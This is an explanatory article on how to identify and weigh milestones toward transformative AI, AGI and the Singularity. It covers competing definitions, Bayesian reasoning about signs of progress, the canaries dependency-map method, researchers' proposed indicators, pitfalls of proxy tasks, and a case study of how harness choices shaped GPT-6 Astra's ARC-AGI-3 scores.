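# How to identify milestones on the way to transformative AI, and why lists of past milestones are hard to make

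## What a milestone is, and what it is supposed to bring closer

In artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is an event that people think marks or causes progress toward a much larger change. The event may be a test result, a new model, a scientific discovery, a law, or a company's decision to stop training. The larger change is most often called transformative AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the Singularity. Journalists, researchers and companies compile lists of these events, often at the end of a year, and readers use them to judge how near the change is.

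Lists of past milestones are harder to make well than they look. The names for advanced AI refer to different things, so an event can bring us closer to one of them but not another. An event may also show how far AI has come or change what happens next, without doing both. And much of what impresses people at the end of a year is what well-informed people already expected at the start of it.

### The end points

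The original definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It is AI that brings on a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of these ways:

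- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself drives the transition.

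Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference matters for identifying milestones because researchers can confirm a transition on that scale only in hindsight, but could in principle test whether a system can do most jobs as soon as it exists.

Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who came across the definition of transformative AI took it to mean a much smaller change, closer to what business writers call a fourth industrial revolution. It charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

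Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, divided transformative AI into three levels. At every level the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Narrowly transformative AI could cause such a change in a single domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one indicator would be a pervasive rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI could also change the long-run measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's definition matches this top level, so two people can use "transformative" for changes of very different size. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*,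 set a different threshold, AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and noted that the field had no consensus on the matter.

AGI describes what a system can do, usually compared with people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and people checked, treat it as a family of related concepts. Their working definition is a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of domains. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead set the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split cognition into ten equally weighted domains and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored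 57%, with zero for the long-term storage of new memories. The score deliberately excludes physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a direct predictor of automation.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term common in expert surveys, usually means a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues use that definition in their chapters, but their summary describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. Such small differences in wording can move forecasts by decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount a 2016 survey in which the median researcher gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. The answer was 120 years when the question was about AI outperforming humans at all jobs, which the surveyors had meant to be logically equivalent.

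Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that AGI was once a term for technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Kagi News, in *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the AGI threshold, which the company defines as autonomous systems outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Experts disagreed, according to the headline of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Such a dispute cannot be settled if one side defines AGI by paid work and the other by the ten cognitive domains.

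The Singularity is an idea about the pace of progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the word "singularity" to this runaway process. He meant the point at which our models of the future stop working because intelligence greater than ours is driving progress. He thought that without superhuman intelligence, the world would get a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

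Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also listed symptoms of its approach, such as the automation of higher and higher level jobs, and a symptom of failure, a levelling-off in hardware performance. But he expected the event that set off the runaway to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. This makes lists of milestones hard to compile, because the most important one might look like routine work when it happens.

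### One event, several end points

Suppose a government runs existing AI models over every message, payment and camera feed in the country, and so watches its whole population for less than any force of human readers would cost. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count widespread AI surveillance among the things that could irreversibly change the power of states without further technical advances. The government's decision would be a large milestone toward narrowly transformative AI. It would not be a milestone toward AGI, because the models would have gained no new abilities. Nor would it bring the Singularity closer, since reading citizens' messages does not help anyone design better machines. Whether it counted toward transformative AI in Karnofsky's larger sense would depend on how the details played out, as he says of surveillance generally.

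Even with a single end point, an event may belong to an early stage or a late one. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then is deployed in widely used products, and then begins to have measurable effects on society. The gaps between stages can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged initial adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the old intervals may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

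Transformative AI may also not arrive on a single day. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that the great transformations of the past seem to have come from clusters of technologies, with no one invention clearly responsible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that if AI progress keeps accelerating, the transition may be better described as a series of transformative changes than as one step. Anyone who claims that an event brought transformative AI closer would then need to say which change, and which stage of that change, they mean.

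### Signs and causes

Many milestones in AI measure progress without causing it. When a model passes a test that earlier models failed, observers learn how far AI has come, but the model would have been just as able if nobody had run the test. Such an event is a milestone as sign. A milestone as cause changes when or how later progress happens.

An event can affect the development of transformative AI while being almost worthless as a sign of progress towards it. According to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work. The company said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause demonstrated no new ability, but it may have changed when later models arrive or how safe they are.

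Other events are both signs of progress and causes of it. AI that speeds up AI research would be evidence of an advanced ability and would also help produce the next advance, which is the mechanism in Good's argument. A sign can also become a cause through people's reactions, as when a striking test result attracts investment that pays for the computers used to train a company's next model.

Causes can also come well before their visible effects. Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been almost certain by 1810, although most of it had yet to happen. If AI follows the same course, the decisive events could come years before any effect appears in economic statistics.

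People who credit an event with "shifting the trajectory" of AI may mean that it brought an earlier date, a faster pace or a different outcome. If an end point is ten years away at the present rate of work, an invention that saves a year of that work brings it to nine years away, and work then continues at the old speed. A tool that makes all the work go 25% faster brings it to eight years away, and saves more time on more distant end points, so that one twenty years away is now sixteen years away. The outcome can also change without the date changing. Vinge believed that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible at all, but that people could set the initial conditions so that it went less badly. In the essay that mentions its pause, OpenAI proposes that developers show sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. A shared rule like that would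 be meant to improve the outcome, though it would probably slow the pace as well.

### How much a sign is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a sign. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the event = odds before it × (chance of the event if arrival is early ÷ chance of the event if arrival is late)

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that transformative AI will arrive early, meaning before a year she has chosen. She then sees an event that was twice as likely if arrival is early as if it is late. Her odds double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If the event was instead 95% likely if arrival is early and 85% likely if it is late, her odds are multiplied by only about 1.12, and her estimate rises to about 22%.

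Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 possible futures, 20 are early and 80 late. The second event happens in 19 of the early futures and 68 of the late ones. Someone who sees it happen is in one of those 87 futures, of which 19, or 22%, are early. The event may have been an impressive feat of engineering, but it raises the estimate by only two points, from 20% to 22%, because it was likely in both early and late futures.

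The same arithmetic covers events that fail to happen. Each row below starts from 20%.

| Chance of the event if arrival is early | Chance if arrival is late | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 85% | 22% | 8% |
| 4% | 2% | 33% | just under 20% |

An expected event changes the estimate more if it fails to happen than if it happens. Here, its happening adds two points and its failure to happen would take away twelve, but a list of past events leaves out such failures. The bottom row shows that an event's rarity doesn't by itself change the estimate either. An event with a 4% chance is far more surprising than one with a 60% chance, but both raise the estimate by the same amount, because the ratio between the event's chances if transformative AI arrives early and if it arrives late is the same. If a rare event was equally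 unlikely in both cases, the estimate should stay at 20%.

Five events that are each twice as likely if arrival is early would together multiply the odds of early arrival by 32, raising its probability from 20% to 89%, but only if each event added information that the others lacked. When one strong new model tops five tests in the same week, the five results are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

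The two chances in the ratio are judgements, because nobody can observe the futures in which transformative AI arrives late and count how often a given result turns up in them. Two careful people may disagree about whether a ratio is 1.1 or 2. They can use the formula to see what they disagree about, but not to settle it. There is no comparable formula for causes, whose importance depends on what would have happened without them.

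### Benchmarks, time horizons and the ECI

Most evidence of AI progress takes one of a few numerical forms. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Test questions can also leak into models' training data.

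A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, the evaluation organisation that developed the measure, times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a four-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, not that the model itself works for four hours. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon.

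The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

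Each of these measures ability in tests. A record on any of them can be a sign that a capability exists, but it provides little information about deployment or effects on society.

### The order of the tests

Judging a claimed milestone starts before the event, with a written statement of which achievements would matter and toward what end point, because the chances in the odds calculation are hard to estimate honestly once the result is known. After the event, examiners first need to confirm that the achievement is what its announcers say it is. Once they have done so, it is worth comparing the achievement with the trend, because an event that arrives on schedule may deserve little more than the two points in the example above. If the result is ahead of the trend, the examiners also need to ask whether AI has gained a new kind of ability or more of an old one. The last test is what the event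 changed, and it applies even to events that revealed no new ability, such as a pause in training.

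## Deciding in advance which achievements would matter

A list of milestones written in advance needs some basis for choosing one achievement over another. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) proposes a procedure for finding "canaries", which are abilities whose arrival gives early warning of transformative AI. The term comes from the canaries that coal miners once took underground because bad air affected the birds first. Cremer and Whittlestone were inspired by a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review by Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, who stressed the importance of identifying such canaries.

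An ability can be a canary for one end point and irrelevant to another. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), a journal version of the work that became a book chapter in 2024, uses election manipulation as an example. People often leave a conversation once they notice they are talking to a bot, so better language processing would make bots more effective at influencing voters. Progress in sentiment analysis (software that detects the attitude behind a piece of text) might therefore be a warning sign for election manipulation, though it might reveal little about HLMI.

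### The canaries method

First, researchers collect milestones from experts in several fields. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers what the methods they use every day cannot do, and asking psychologists which human capacities machines lack. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the steps to human-level AI, because these researchers' training does not equip them to answer. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. For example, if experts complain that neural networks need too many examples, the milestone is learning efficiently from small amounts of data.

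The experts then meet in mixed groups and draw a dependency map. An arrow from one ability to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. The first need not be enough to produce the second, and each group can decide whether an arrow means that the first is necessary. The map may be a plain diagram or a "fuzzy cognitive map", in which every ability has a value between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present) and every arrow can have a weight. A computer can then calculate how much a rise in one value should raise the values of the abilities that depend on it.

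Finally, the experts count the arrows leaving each ability. The abilities with far more arrows than the rest are the canaries. The 2021 version also includes bottlenecks, which are abilities that offer the only route to something important, even if few arrows leave them. Someone still has to decide how many arrows make an ability a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone lean toward a low threshold, because monitoring a false canary wastes some effort, but missing a real one could mean losing the chance to prepare.

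Counting the arrows on a map of how advances depend on each other is useful because some advances speed up many others. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, arguably laid the foundation for unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Anyone who had mapped those dependencies beforehand would have had reason to expect progress in all three. But a good map of what AI lacks also shows researchers what to work on, and Cremer and Whittlestone warn that publishing one could bring transformative AI closer.

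### The trial

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on HLMI, which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as philosophy, cognitive psychology and animal cognition. They asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do and which of its limitations other people seemed not to notice. The answers yielded 34 milestones, including grammar, object permanence, causal reasoning and conscious perception.

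Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, without a meeting of experts. They gave the arrows no weights and described the map as one of many possible mappings. The canaries they identified from it are therefore two people's hypotheses, informed by the interviews.

Two abilities had the most outgoing arrows. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to turn raw input into abstract, discrete parts that a system can recombine, much as algebra lets *x* stand for any number. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory depended on it. The other was flexible memory itself, the ability to store knowledge, recognise it and reuse it in new situations. The 2021 version added a third canary, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intention.

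On the part of the map around flexible memory, one arrow comes in and five go out.

| Arrow | Cremer and Whittlestone's reason for it |
|---|---|
| Symbol-like representations → flexible memory | Storing rich input requires compressed and therefore abstract representations. |
| Flexible memory → reinterpretation | To revise an old conclusion, a system must retrieve what it stored and alter it. |
| Flexible memory → learning from dynamic data | As the data change, the system must find and modify what it stored earlier. |
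| Flexible memory → continual learning | Learning over time also means retrieving and modifying earlier information. |
| Flexible memory → navigating brittle environments | When a reward comes long after the action, the system must remember what it did and keep updating its best guess about what works. |
| Flexible memory → analogical reasoning | Comparing two things requires retrieving a representation of the one observed earlier. |

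An example of the fifth row is a system that orders stock for a shop in March and receives the sales results in June. It has to connect those results to the earlier order.

Flexible memory has five outgoing arrows, but that number depends on how finely the list divides abilities. The list defines continual learning as learning continuously as new data arrives, and learning from dynamic data as learning from a continually changing stream of data. These may be one ability under two names, and Cremer and Whittlestone give a single reason for both arrows. They kept each expert's own terms, and they warn that several milestones may turn out to describe the same problem. Merging the two kinds of learning would leave flexible memory with four outgoing arrows, and merging reinterpretation as well would leave three. Flexible memory might then no longer stand out from the other abilities, even though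 we had learned nothing new about AI. Anyone using the method should combine near-duplicates before counting.

### The map in hindsight

By 2025 AI systems had reached several of the abilities on the list. Language models routinely wrote grammatical sentences. Mathematical reasoning, which the list defines to include developing and searching for proofs, had also improved a lot. An OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

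Reading comprehension is less clear-cut, because the list defines it as following narratives, themes and relations between characters in long texts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that OpenAI's o3 model (2025) did a decent job of tasks like comparison shopping, which involves reading reviews and working out which features matter. But Steve Newman (2025) repeated another writer's observation that language models struggled with long contexts, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*

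AI systems had not achieved continual learning. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that even a much more competent system built like o3 could not acquire new skills from experience without an explicit update to its training, and they called learning on the fly an open research problem. Newman saw no obvious progress on long-term memory. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. These judgements all concern systems from 2025 or earlier, so a newer model could have the ability.

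The order in which the abilities arrived seems to fit the map's arrows, but this is a weak test of the map. Flexible memory was missing, and so was continual learning, which depends on it. Grammar and mathematical reasoning arrived without flexible memory, but their arrows come from symbol-like representations. If an arrow means only that progress on one ability makes progress on another more likely, almost any order of arrival is compatible with the map. An ability that arrived while the one it depends on was still missing would be more informative.

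Long tasks come close to being such a case. The map has an arrow from flexible memory to brittle environments, where feedback is unclear and slow. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 estimated that AI systems could do one to two hours of software engineering work, even though those systems had little or no lasting memory. Programming is an imperfect example because it gives quicker feedback than the definition describes. A model can often complete a single task without such a memory because the text it is working from includes a record of its earlier actions. The map didn't account for substitutes like this, though its arrow may still hold for work that lasts months.

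Symbol-like representations are a harder case, because the definition concerns what goes on inside a system and researchers cannot easily tell whether language models have them. The models may have already reached this canary without anyone announcing it, or they may have learned grammar and mathematics another way. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about definitions of AGI that refer to a system's internals. An ability can only serve as an early warning if somebody can tell when systems develop it, which is a good reason to prefer milestones that describe what a system does.

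### What people would watch for now

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about AI that contributes to AI research and development. Eleven worked, or had worked, at the companies that build the most advanced models, and nine were academics. Milestones came up in 22 of the interviews. Participants mentioned coding most often, eight times. They mentioned existence proofs, which are single demonstrations that something is possible even if the system cannot yet do it reliably, five times. Productivity growth and the uplift AI gives researchers came up three times each.

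Some answers were specific enough to check. One professor would watch for a model that produces 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, since it could then rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library widely used in AI research. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested an AI system that trains a seven-billion-parameter model almost unaided. A doctoral student would be impressed if AI proposed a new way of refining trained models and verified that it worked on models of around 30 billion parameters.

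A researcher at a leading AI company wanted to know when models would reach a 40-hour time horizon, and guessed that it might take another five doublings. Five doublings multiply the horizon by 32, which implies a starting horizon of about 75 minutes. The researcher assumed a doubling every four months, which puts the milestone 20 months after the interview, in spring 2027.

Coding tops the list because many participants think it leads directly to research. The same company researcher said a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning R&D. However, 15 participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, AI could write excellent code for years without taking over research. A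 better milestone would then be one an industry researcher suggested: rising scores on tests of how well models judge research ideas in fields outside their training.

Cremer and Whittlestone's experts mostly named mental faculties, whereas Field and colleagues' participants mostly named things that a system would produce. Much of this difference comes from the questions. Cremer and Whittlestone asked what stood between deep learning and HLMI, while Field and colleagues asked what would indicate that AI was speeding up its own development. Neither sample was random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part, and found ten of them through professional contacts and referrals. Eight mentions against five is therefore a poor guide to what the field as a whole believes.

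People outside AI companies may not be able to see these milestones. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. One forecasting researcher said that keeping the most advanced systems internal would itself be a sign of rapid progress.

Sarma and colleagues choose indicators by the disagreement that each would help to settle:

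- Scores on reasoning problems unlike anything in the training data bear on whether present methods can lead to AGI.
- The share of AI research that AI automates bears on how fast progress could become.
- Productivity statistics and the depth of adoption bear on how quickly new abilities change the economy.
- The cost of training runs, and whether models still improve as it rises, bears on whether developers face diminishing returns.
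- Tests of abilities with national security implications, such as hacking, bear on whether models are moving from knowledge to action.

They caution against treating these indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and none of these achievements on its own led to a dramatic change in policy. They also recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. This is consistent with their caution because the triggers only commit people to rethinking their assumptions, not to deciding years ahead what to do about a system that doesn't exist yet.

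Newman's approach comes closest to the odds calculation. He defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. He described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could defend, then looked for observable differences between them.

On the slow path, models excel only at self-contained tasks with clear right answers. Most jobs also involve other kinds of work, which limits the gains. If AI makes half of a job ten times faster and leaves the other half alone, the whole job gets only 1.8 times faster, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. By 2035 AI is part of everyday life but has not drastically changed how the world works. On the fast path, developers find ways to train models on messy problems, AI systems learn continuously, and AI does more and more of the work of developing AI. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before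 the end of 2028.

His indicators include reasoning gains that extend beyond mathematics and code, widespread use of AI agents on tasks lasting hours, adoption by people who are not enthusiasts, and continued rapid growth in spending on data centres. He also expected that a fast path to AGI would need at least one fundamentally new technique a year. If AGI was only a few years off, there should be major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

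Newman attached dates to his milestones, so a lack of progress by then also counts as evidence. Anyone writing such a list can record how likely each entry is on each path, which gives the two probabilities needed for the odds calculation. Agreeing on whether the progress happened is harder. For example, people could disagree about whether a model "consistently wows people", which is one of Newman's tests. He discusses the wording of milestones separately in *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities*.

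All three lists include AI's contribution to AI research. Newman calls it probably the most important question, though he doubts that anyone outside the leading companies will be able to see the answer, and the speed-up is also hard to measure. Memory remains on Newman's list as continuous learning, but it is not among the milestones that Field and colleagues report. If the 2020 map is even roughly right, this omission is important, because flexible memory would make several other abilities more likely to follow.

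### Are there thresholds worth watching for?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would not be a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapons, whose explosions were unmistakable and quickly affected the war and world politics. They argue that AGI's arrival would be neither obvious nor quick to have effects. They expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity did, because companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganise. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. On this view, a company's declaration that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

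A list of milestones would still be useful even if most of this were true. The canaries method does not need sudden effects, and if AI spreads slowly, there is more time between the warning and the change. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI may become able to automate most tasks at vastly different times in different sectors, and we could write a milestone for each sector. In 2025 they in effect supplied one by observing that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel. Their objection does count against lists made up only of test results if the end point is economic. Such lists also need entries about deployment, such as the share of insurance claims that AI settles without a person checking them.

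The most important disagreement is about how far AI could accelerate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it could do so without limit. They cite obstacles including limits on computing, data that can only come from interaction with the real world, and researchers' tendency to herd around popular ideas. But they accept that they could be wrong, and they think it is important to have early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. They add that definitions of AGI don't help with this, because a system might count as AGI while being far from recursive self-improvement, or be close to it without counting as AGI. So they would drop AGI from the list of milestones and keep the automation of AI research.

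Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on building AGI, has the opposite worry, that a large change could come with little warning. He argues that partial progress toward AGI is nearly invisible until the parts work together. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right. A system that does each of the first nine correctly 99% of the time, and the tenth 5% of the time, completes the job in fewer than 5% of attempts. If its developers raise the tenth step to 99%, it completes the job in about 90% of attempts. Someone who tested only the whole job would not have seen that the system could already do nine of the steps reliably.

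Recent AI does not fit the strongest version of this argument. Models became useful at writing, mathematics and programming while they still lacked long-term memory, and each advance was visible. In the ten-step example, too, testing each step separately would have shown that only one was holding the system back. But Goertzel's point still applies to whole jobs that depend on a missing ability. One of Field and colleagues' participants made the related suggestion that rapid self-improvement becomes more likely as models become less uneven, because they no longer get stuck where they are weak. It therefore makes sense to test the weakest abilities separately, since an improvement in one of them could matter more than another record in something models already do well.

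## Checking that the achievement is what it is said to be

A system can satisfy the wording of a milestone without having the ability that its author had in mind. In his essay on better milestones, Newman sets four requirements that would help to prevent this:

- The milestone is clear enough that people can agree on whether a system has reached it.
- It relates to something important in the progress of AI, such as a crucial ability or an effect on the economy.
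- It measures what we care about directly. It doesn't rely on a proxy task, which is an easily scored task that stands in for the real one.
- It has no degenerate solutions, which are ways of meeting the wording without the ability behind it.

Newman knew of no organised set of milestones that met all four.

Chess was an early proxy task for whether a computer could think, which is hard to measure, because playing chess well seemed to require reasoning. But programs came to play excellent chess by searching through possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, with no general ability to reason. The bar exam, which most American lawyers have to pass before they can practise, turned out to be a poor proxy too. Newman argues that GPT-4 could pass it by drawing on a huge amount of training text, although it lacked the memory, reliable reasoning and grasp of facts that legal work demands.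 The exam works for people because someone who can pass it usually has those other abilities, but a machine that passes may lack them.

Exams and games are easy to score because they supply everything needed to complete them, which real work rarely does. Newman notes that forecasters often underestimated AI's progress on artificial tasks and overestimated its progress on self-driving cars, and he doesn't think this is a coincidence.

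Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of stories, aphorisms and poetry that was written by a program called Racter and published in 1984. One long passage is about whether a skipping jackal will eat a crow. The book could have counted as the first published fiction by an AI, but Newman thinks it would probably never have been published if a person had written it.

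"An AI does X for the first time" is a weak claim because a single success makes it true, however many failures came before. A system that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The success may also come from a lenient judge or an unusually easy case of X. In the Turing test, a judge converses with a computer and a person and has to tell them apart. Programs "passed" it as early as the 1960s because the judges were unqualified. As an example of an easy case, an AI could make its first unsupervised contribution to open-source software by correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation.

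A claim about a success rate on real work is harder to satisfy by accident. Newman suggests taking a random sample of open requests for fixes to public software and measuring what share an AI can resolve to the maintainers' satisfaction. He also points out that once AI can handle the easy requests, people will use it to clear them, leaving the ones it can't handle. The measured rate could then stay flat while AI improves.

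### Six questions to ask

Many claimed milestones are test results, and asking the following questions reveals most of the problems with them. Two of the questions come first because a cost or success rate describes only one particular setup.

1. Who ran the test? A company that tests its own model can choose the conditions and decide which results to publish.
2. What harness did they use? A harness is the software around a model during a test, which supplies tools, memory and instructions.
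3. What did it cost? An expensive success may show that something is possible long before it is practical.
4. How often did the model succeed? The best of many attempts can be much better than a typical one.
5. Had the model seen the material in training? If so, it may have recalled the answer without working anything out.
6. Have outsiders confirmed the result? Their confirmation is worth most if they know the subject and gain nothing from the claim.

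### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two very different scores appeared for it on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test is a collection of simple two-dimensional games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

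Neither number is the share of games that Astra won. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the scoring rule, which compares the AI's actions with a human baseline and squares the result:

score on a level = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the AI took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores 1%. A model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score roughly 63%. A model that matched the baseline on 63% of the levels and failed the rest would get about the same score if all levels counted equally, so we can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

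ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses itself, so the difference doesn't come from a company testing its own model. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

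In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already argued that these features matter. It reported that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time, and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra later replaced, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

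ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. These are the scores, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
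| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level of effort. Still, $19,000 is a lot for a set of puzzle games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Its testing policy caps a run at $10,000, and every Astra run in the table exceeded that cap.

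The policy also states that ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average of several. This matters more for the Standard scores, which vary widely and even rise from 17.5% to 35.2% when the effort drops from low to none. With the adapter, all six runs scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. They were not exact repeats, but one lucky run can't explain six high scores. The 99.9% is the highest of the six, and "about 98%" would be a fair summary.

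Memorisation is an unlikely but possible explanation for the scores. ARC Prize keeps these games off the internet and requires the companies it tests not to retain them. But it has to send each game through a company's servers to run the test, and it acknowledges that some could leak over time, which is why it calls the set "semi-private". ARC Prize publishes replays, so outsiders can watch what Astra did. It takes donations from AI companies, but under its policy donors have no say over methods or timing.

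The 62.7% score supports a comparison between models, because they all get the same harness. Sol scored 7.8% with that harness, so Astra was a large advance. The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra, together with OpenAI's memory features, can learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as people do. In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize took that baseline from about 500 members of the public, using the median among those who completed each level. Many people do worse, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

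Neither figure supports the comparison that spread most widely. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% in a results table and disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. That comparison shows a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the same harness. The technology news site TNW repeated the comparison and later corrected itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

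OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and that its settings are closer to real-world use and not specific to this benchmark. This defence is reasonable, because a person playing the game remembers what she was thinking a move ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage.

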